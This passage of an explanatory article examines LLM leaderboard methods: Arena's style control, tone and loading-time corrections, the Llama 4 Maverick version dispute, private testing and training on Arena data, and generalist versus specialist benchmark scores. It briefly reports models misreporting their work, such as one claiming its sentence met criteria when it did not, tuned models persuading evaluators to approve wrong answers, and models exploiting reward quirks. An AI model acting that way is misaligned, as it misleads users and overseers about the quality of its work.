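GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had ranked level with much bigger models but fell after the correction for style. This would be expected if tuning had taught small models to write like large ones without giving them all of the same ability. The top model stayed first, so style did not explain the whole ranking. On prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

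### Tone, loading time and the current default

LMSYS adapted style control from a correction for length that Dubois and colleagues added in 2024 to AlpacaEval, a test with an LLM judge. That correction uses the term

tanh(d / s)

where d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then flattens. It is 0.76 when d equals s, 0.96 at twice s and 0.995 at three times s, so further length makes almost no difference. Unlike Arena's ratio, it treats 20 against 40 tokens the same as 500 against 520.

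In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the regression. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones, and the number of emojis had almost no effect. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected ranking, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

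Voters did not always prefer the more positive answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers beat negative ones equally often. But very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time.

LMArena's sample answers suggest a reason. The very negative one bluntly but correctly rejects a nonsensical question about transporting Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The negative one complains about the wording of a riddle and then gets it wrong, giving a girl seven sisters instead of one. If cases like the second are common, some voters who seem to be penalizing a bad tone are really penalizing a wrong answer.

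Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) is a rival leaderboard that collects votes inside a chat application. The application sometimes asks users to compare the next answer from their current model with one from an unnamed opponent. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Scale AI corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Together, these corrections moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

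The correction for loading time is the most debatable. Users tended to prefer slower answers, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought. Correcting for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning from second to seventh. But this version is slow because it reasons before answering, and Scale AI found that the reasoning versions of Claude models did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Where reasoning makes an answer both slower and better, the correction may remove a real gain in capability.

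Arena's default text ranking has included style control since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models in the same way. Style control corrects for the four original features of length, headers, lists and bold text, but not for tone or emojis. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. For search, the company made the uncorrected version the default in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently.

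Since May 2026, Arena's regression has also included terms for two biases unrelated to writing style. In 2025, LMArena noticed that Gemini models did worse in later rounds of a conversation, after other models had contributed answers, and that the decline was smaller when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. In 2026, the company began to collect votes in the middle of ordinary chats and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the earlier answers.

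### What the correction leaves open

The regression cannot show why longer answers win. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that written-out reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. The length coefficient may then include an improvement that came from the reasoning.

In the worked example, suppose that extra information rather than length earned A 0.20 of the 0.30 that the regression attributed to style. A fair correction would then remove only 0.10, leaving A about 53 points ahead instead of 18, with a win rate of 57.6% instead of 52.6%. The votes alone are not enough to determine the right split. LMSYS planned randomized trials to find out. Tests that change an answer's style but keep its content come closer to isolating the effect of style.

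The size of the correction also depends on whose votes are used to estimate it. *RSI Arena* fitted the length coefficient on two batches of its own votes and got 0.169 and 0.394, compared with Arena's 0.249. Both estimates are uncertain, and chance could explain the difference. But the larger coefficient would subtract more than twice as many points from a long-winded model's score as the smaller one.

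Style features that the regression does not measure still affect the rating. Confident wording, flattery and jargon can affect a vote, and *compar:IA* cites evidence that the opening of an answer has a disproportionate influence. Developers who know that Arena corrects for length have a reason to seek votes through features it does not correct for. Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar substitution of one feature for another when models are trained on repaired reward models.

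The greatest weakness of style-corrected votes as a measure of capability is that they can still reward a convincing error. When two answers have the same length and formatting, all the style terms are zero and the vote counts in full, whichever answer is right. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators approved more wrong answers after tuning even though they earned more for correct verdicts, an incentive Arena's voters don't have.

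In one of LMArena's samples of a neutral tone, the user asked for a ten-word sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last. The model said its sentence met the criteria, but the sentence had nine words and did not follow the pattern. A voter could catch this mistake by counting, but many other errors are harder to check. Style control estimates which answers people would prefer at equal length and formatting, but it is unknown how closely that preference tracks correctness.

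### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, after a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had earned a high place on Arena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results for public review and promised to add the released version to the ranking.

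Willison later said the experimental version had topped the leaderboard. It was still among the leaders in votes from April to July 2025. The uncorrected example ratings in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* place it six points above Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The released version did much worse on SEAL Showdown in September 2025. It came last of 13 models before the style correction and shared 12th place after it, 28 points below a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison is rough because the two leaderboards have different voters, only one set of ratings is corrected for style, and some of the 13 models were newer than Llama 4. Still, one would expect a difference in this direction if customizing the model for human preference had won it votes.

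These votes cannot show whether the customized version was also better at solving problems. It dropped after the correction for tone and emojis, which suggests that its style accounted for some of its success.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, now requires developers who want a score published before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model.

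### Private testing and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Developers can also gain from Arena by entering several unreleased versions of a model under codenames and choosing which to release after seeing the scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private entries from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

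Choosing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if all the entries are the same model, because chance makes their measured ratings differ. The highest of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. To demonstrate the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

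They also simulated private testing, but they describe the result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also objected that the gain in the simulation depended on how much the simulated versions varied, a figure that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. In LMArena's own analysis, a developer who tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and the gain fades as new votes come in.

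A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models should be overrated by about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points.

If the versions really differ, however, the one with the highest score also tends to be one that voters prefer, and it will keep that advantage when new votes are collected. LMArena sees this as a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But votes can do this only to the extent that voters recognize the best model. Choosing among 27 versions by their votes is a crude form of preference tuning, and if the votes partly reward style, the choice will too.

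The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated privilege of a few companies. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine in 2025. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena sells evaluations to AI developers.

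Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a set number of versions, for example three at a time. Arena has not adopted either proposal. Its April 2026 policy still allows developers to test several versions and receive the results privately. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

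### Training on Arena data

Testing on Arena also gives developers data, because they can see the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. They put the share of fully open-source models at 8.9%, while LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues had a separate category, at 29.7%, for models with downloadable parameters but without fully open development, and the two categories total 38.6%.

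Developers can use past prompts to prepare for future ones because users repeat themselves. In Singh and colleagues' December 2024 sample, 7.3% of prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena has since strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, but its 2026 policy still provides for sharing conversations with developers to help them improve unreleased models.

To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a base model with 7 billion parameters. The copies had the same amount of SFT, but Arena conversations made up a different share of the examples. The rest came from a mixture of instruction following, multilingual tasks, maths and code. Singh and colleagues then tested the copies on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also gave them MMLU:

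| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

After training on Arena data, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while its knowledge scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains did not generalize beyond Arena-like prompts. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would improve as much with human voters.

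The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The Arena data differed in its answers as well as its prompts, so the copies trained on it may have learned to write like the models that produced those answers. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT's conversations could impress raters with their style without improving in the underlying skills. The Arena-Hard results are not broken down by style and correctness, so they do not show how much of the gain came from style.

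The evidence that nothing else improved is also limited. The copy trained with 30% Arena data lost more MMLU accuracy than the copy with 70%, so accuracy did not fall steadily as the share of Arena data grew. MMLU mainly measures knowledge, so its scores might not reflect an improvement in written maths or coding. Because the training was SFT, the experiment tests the effect of imitating Arena conversations, not the effect of the votes.

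Feuer and colleagues, who did train on preferences, also found higher Arena-Hard scores alongside slightly lower knowledge scores.

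## What category scores show about generalist and specialist models

An average over many benchmarks has the same weakness as a leaderboard rating. It mixes tests of whether answers are correct with tests of whether a judge likes them, so a reader who sees only the average can't tell which kind of test a model does well on. This matters most for specialist models, which developers train mainly for one field, such as mathematics or code.

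Ettinger and colleagues compared their generalist, OLMo 3 Think 7B, with OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B, a specialist in maths, code and science from the chip company NVIDIA. They ran both models through the same tests three times and averaged the results. These are six of the tests:

| Test | What it measures | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 73.1 | 64.6 |
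| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 80.7 | 77.8 |
| IFEval | Explicit instructions | 42.5 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | An LLM judge's preference | 8.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety tests | Responses to unsafe requests | 30.3 | 70.7 |
| Average of the six | | 52.9 | 71.4 |

The generalist's average is 18.5 points higher, but the specialist did better in mathematics, programming and knowledge. Someone choosing a model for contest problems by average score would pick the one that is worse at them.

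The specialist leads on the first three tests by about 6 points and trails on the last three by about 43, so the last three dominate an average with equal weights. If the first three tests together had a weight of w, the specialist's lead would be

6.2w − 43.2(1 − w)

which is zero when w is 0.875. The generalist therefore stays ahead until maths, code and knowledge make up seven eighths of the average. The right weights depend on what the user wants the model for.

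The generalist also leads on IFEval, which is scored by a program rather than a judge, so its lead is not entirely due to more pleasing answers. The specialist lacks the useful skill of following explicit instructions, or at least does not use it reliably on that test.

Across the 17 tests Ettinger and colleagues ran, the generalist averaged 67.1 and the specialist 56.6. Five tests account for the whole gap: two of instruction following, AlpacaEval, the safety tests and a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic. On the other 12, the specialist averaged about one point higher. In maths and code, the specialist won clearly on two years of AIME and on LiveCodeBench, but the generalist was slightly ahead on two other maths tests and on two sets of short Python tasks.

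### When the form of an answer lowers the score

The specialist scored 22.4 on ZebraLogic and the generalist 66.5. This is odd because the specialist was better at contest mathematics, which also takes long chains of deduction. ZebraLogic requires solutions in JSON, a strict format for structured data, so the specialist may have lost credit for correct solutions that the grading program couldn't read. Ettinger and colleagues did not test this explanation. Testing it would require reading the specialist's failed answers and counting how many contained the right solution in the wrong format.

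A clearer case is Rnj-1 Instruct, a model with about 8 billion parameters that Essential AI built for code and science. Ettinger and colleagues measured its accuracy on AIME 2025 at 16.1% (about 5 of 30 problems), while Essential AI had reported 43.3% (13 of 30). Ettinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that the model writes code even in reply to ordinary chat requests, and that their evaluation does not run code on chat tasks. A program that would have printed the right answer therefore gets no credit.

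Essential AI warns in its documentation for Rnj-1 that the model has a "strong inclination to write code, even for non-code tasks" and recommends a standing instruction to prevent it. Ettinger and colleagues used that instruction, but the discrepancy remained.

The low score is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability, but it does reflect how useful the model is in a chat window, where a user who asks for a number and gets a program still has no answer. The tendency to write code probably doesn't fully explain the score, though, because Rnj-1 also scored below its developer's figures on two coding tests (64.8 against 75.7, and 79.3 against 83.5), where code is the expected answer. Ettinger and colleagues left Rnj-1 and other specialist models, such as Qwen Coder, out of their tables.

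### Why the gap does not measure preference tuning

NVIDIA's specialist had no preference tuning. According to NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B*, the company trained it from the base model Qwen2.5-7B using only SFT, on 5 million answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528. The generalist went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. This difference suggests, but does not establish, that preference tuning taught the generalist to follow instructions and chat well, and perhaps made it worse at mathematics.

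The generalist's SFT checkpoint rules out most of that explanation. Before preference tuning with DPO, it already led the specialist by about 35 points on each of IFEval, AlpacaEval and the safety tests, which is between 77% and 88% of the final gaps.

The SFT data are a more likely cause. OLMo 3 Think's 2.3 million examples included about 360,000 on following precise instructions, 90,000 from general conversation and 90,000 on safety. NVIDIA also included some instruction-following data, but nearly everything else it lists is maths, code, science or tool use.

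An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows how strongly such choices affect category scores. They trained an earlier OLMo model by SFT on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 examples of another kind added:

| SFT data | MATH | Python tasks | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 74.6 | 35.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| With general conversation | 74.0 | 28.7 | 48.8 | 38.5 |
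| With precise instructions | 74.5 | 25.0 | 70.4 | 34.2 |

Adding conversation doubled the judge's score, and adding instructions nearly doubled the IFEval score, while mathematics scores hardly changed. A model can therefore gain or lose most of its chat ability through SFT alone. The broader training also lowered the Python scores, though scores on a second coding test did not fall when Ettinger and colleagues added conversation.

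Even these data do not explain the whole difference between the two 7B models, because their base models and the models that wrote their SFT answers also differ. The gap between two finished models reflects all these differences, and only a comparison that starts from one SFT checkpoint can isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Training on one subject or several

Reinforcement learning can also produce a specialist. Ettinger and colleagues took the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 Think 7B and trained one copy only on requests with explicit instructions, using a program to check compliance. They trained another copy on a mixture of maths, code, instructions and general chat. Both reached similar IFEval scores, but the first copy's AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose, while the second copy's AlpacaEval score stayed high.

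A program that counts words or looks for a required phrase gives full marks to a clumsy answer that meets the rule. Training on that reward alone does nothing to keep the rest of the answer readable. Ettinger and colleagues credit the LLM judge's reward in the mixture with keeping chat answers well formed. AlpacaEval also relies on an LLM judge, so the experiment shows that training on a judge's reward helps to preserve scores given by a judge. It does not show that the instruction-only model became worse at solving problems.

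The copy trained on mixed subjects earned less reward in each subject during training than copies trained on that subject alone, but it did as well or better on the tests. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing subjects makes a model less likely to exploit quirks of any one reward. But when they ran reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, the mixed run improved less in each subject than the single-subject runs. A generalist may therefore need more training to match a specialist in the specialist's field.

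A model's score from an LLM judge can still fall when the model is trained on a mix of tasks. OLMo 3 Think 32B had 750 steps of mixed reinforcement learning, and for version 3.1 the developers continued to 2,300 steps on the same data. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and the score on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar kinds of instruction, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The score on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Because the two versions share a base model, SFT and DPO, the extra reinforcement learning is the obvious cause of both the gains and the loss. A comparison with NVIDIA's model could not establish this.

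### Categories in MT-Bench and Arena

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced a test of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, role-play, reasoning, maths, coding, information extraction, STEM and humanities. Vicuna-13B, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations, was noticeably worse than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in reasoning, maths and coding. This is consistent with what Gudibande and colleagues found in the same year, that imitation copies style more easily than skill.

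Category scores can also show a gain that the overall score does not. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) uses MT-Bench to test an add-on for structured argument, partly because the add-on might help in some categories without raising the overall score. However, a single answer can noticeably change a category score. Each category has ten questions of two parts each, so its score is the average of 20 marks, and one answer that goes from 2 out of 10 to 10 raises it by 0.4. The marks also come from an LLM judge, which may not have a reference answer to compare against.

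Arena's categories are based on far more data. In November 2025, Arena added rankings for eight occupational fields, including software, medicine and law, and a ranking called Arena Expert for the most specialized requests. Expert requests make up 5.5% of the total, while the older category of hard prompts makes up about a third.

Some models that score about the same in general use get very different scores on expert requests. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which gives style-corrected ratings from December 1, 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points in general use and Grok 4.1 had 1465, so votes between them should be almost evenly split. On expert requests they had 1545 and 1440, a gap that means Opus should win about 65% of votes. Models that reason before answering tended to score higher on expert requests than in general use, by a median of 15 points, while the others scored a median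 of 9 points lower. But Opus 4.5 gained more without extended reasoning than with it.

Expert category scores are still based on votes. Experts may be better at spotting errors, or they may have different tastes, and their requests differ from everyone else's. We cannot tell from a change in rating which of these differences caused it.

The software category shows how much votes on a subject can differ from test results. Arena (2026) placed Qwen3-Coder-480B, a coding specialist, 191st of 427 models in the overall text ranking of November 22 and 172nd on requests about software and IT. Two older coding specialists, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, also ranked higher in the software category, by 17 and 26 places. Specialization seems to help a little, but Granite 4.2 3B, a small general model, rose 44 places. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a generalist about half the size of Qwen3-Coder, was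 well ahead of it in both rankings.

The OLMo models make the contrast with test scores plain:

| Model | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | Arena rank, software | Arena rank, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 54.7 | 57.9 | 239 | 257 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 83.5 | 72.5 | 257 | 290 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 83.3 | 78.1 | 292 | 312 |

The Instruct model, which answers directly, does much worse on both tests, but voters rank it highest of the three, even on software. The extra reinforcement learning that improved the Think model's mathematics and instruction following came with a lower rank and a lower AlpacaEval score. Ranks exaggerate small differences when many models are nearly tied. The software questions people ask in chat are also seldom contest problems, and voters may reasonably prefer a model that explains a setting clearly to one that solves harder puzzles. Still, the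 software ranking puts these three models in the wrong order for programming ability.

### Medical specialists

Medicine is a good field for comparing specialist and generalist models because its tasks range from recalling facts to writing advice. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) compared MedGemma, Google's medical model, with leading general models on psychiatric tasks. MedGemma, though much smaller, averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.2% and DeepSeek-R1 at 80.4%.

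Despite the near tie, the models had opposite strengths. MedGemma beat almost every generalist at classifying specific disorders, and its 87.4% on multiple-choice knowledge questions was one of the highest scores. It scored 81.7% on writing treatment plans, while the best generalists, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 with reasoning turned on, reached about 96%. *PsychiatryBench* attributes this gap to the generalists' greater skill at multi-step reasoning and using context. That may be right, but a treatment plan has no single correct wording, so its score could also depend partly on how well the model writes.

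The result does not show what medical training did for MedGemma, because the generalists differ from it in size and many other ways. Measuring that effect requires comparing a specialist with its parent model. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) made such comparisons using questions about the critical reading of biomedical articles. MedGemma and its parent, Gemma 3, scored about the same, and in several other pairs the parent did better. The researchers had expected the specialists to score higher but concluded that the evidence did not support this. These comparisons hold the base model nearly constant, but they measure the combined effect of the specialist's additional training, not the effect of any one stage.

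A general model may also need little extra training to match a specialist. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) tested models that read medical images as well as text. The specialists' advantages varied by field and model family, and a general model with light additional training often equalled or beat a specialist used as supplied.

### How to read a breakdown

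Category scores give little evidence about which stage of training made the difference between models unless the models share a base, so that is the first thing to check in any breakdown. Scores for models with different bases can still help a user choose between them.

The prompts and limits should also be the same and suit both models. Ettinger and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, and NVIDIA's specialist solved 73.1% of AIME 2025. NVIDIA allowed up to 64,000 tokens and reported 78.2%. The lower limit may have cut off some of the specialist's longer solutions and so understated its lead, although other settings may also have differed. Tests also need to be identified by version as well as name. The same specialist scored 82.3 on version 3 of LiveCodeBench in one evaluation and 63.3 on version 6 in the other.

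Scores based on answers that a program can check deserve the most weight as evidence of capability, provided that the program reads each model's answers correctly. A judge's marks and users' votes are better treated as measures of approval. Some newer rankings fall between the two. For example, since June 2026 Arena has also ranked models on longer tasks by what happens during the work, such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval.

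Small gaps need error bars. Ettinger and colleagues repeated each test three times on 14 models and found that scores varied most on GPQA, the science test, with a standard deviation of 1.48 points, and very little on MMLU, at 0.22. The difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of

standard deviation × √(2/3)

or about 1.2 points for GPQA. A gap of less than 2.4 points on that test could easily be chance, while on MMLU 0.4 points would be enough to rule out variation between runs.

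Repeating a test does not remove the chance variation that comes from which questions it includes. AIME has 30 problems, so the score of a model that can solve about 70% of such problems has a standard error of up to 8 points, however many times the test is run. The specialist's 8.5-point lead in 2025 would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing because the specialist also led by 5.4 points on the 2024 problems.

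When two models answer the same questions, it is better to compare them question by question. *CareMedEval dataset* used McNemar's test, which ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If only model A was right on b questions and only model B on c, the test computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. Suppose A answers 15 more questions correctly than B out of 500. If A alone was right on 60 and B alone on 45, the result is 2.1, and the lead could be luck. If the numbers are 25 and 10, the lead is the same 15 questions but the result is 6.4, which is unlikely to be luck.

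Developers of a specialist model collect as many problems in its field as they can find, so its training data may include test questions. This contamination can make the model look better than it is. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* therefore recommends that developers disclose which benchmarks their models have seen. Ettinger and colleagues filtered their post-training data for test questions, but their filter counted a match only if at least half of a question's eight-word sequences appeared in a training example, so it could miss reworded questions.

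They also checked for memorization in a way that does not depend on wording. They trained the OLMo 3 base model with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. In earlier work on other models, such training had raised scores, apparently because it brought out memorized answers. OLMo 3's scores stayed flat or fell, which is good evidence that its base model had not memorized those tests. No such check is available for the specialist's scores in the same table.
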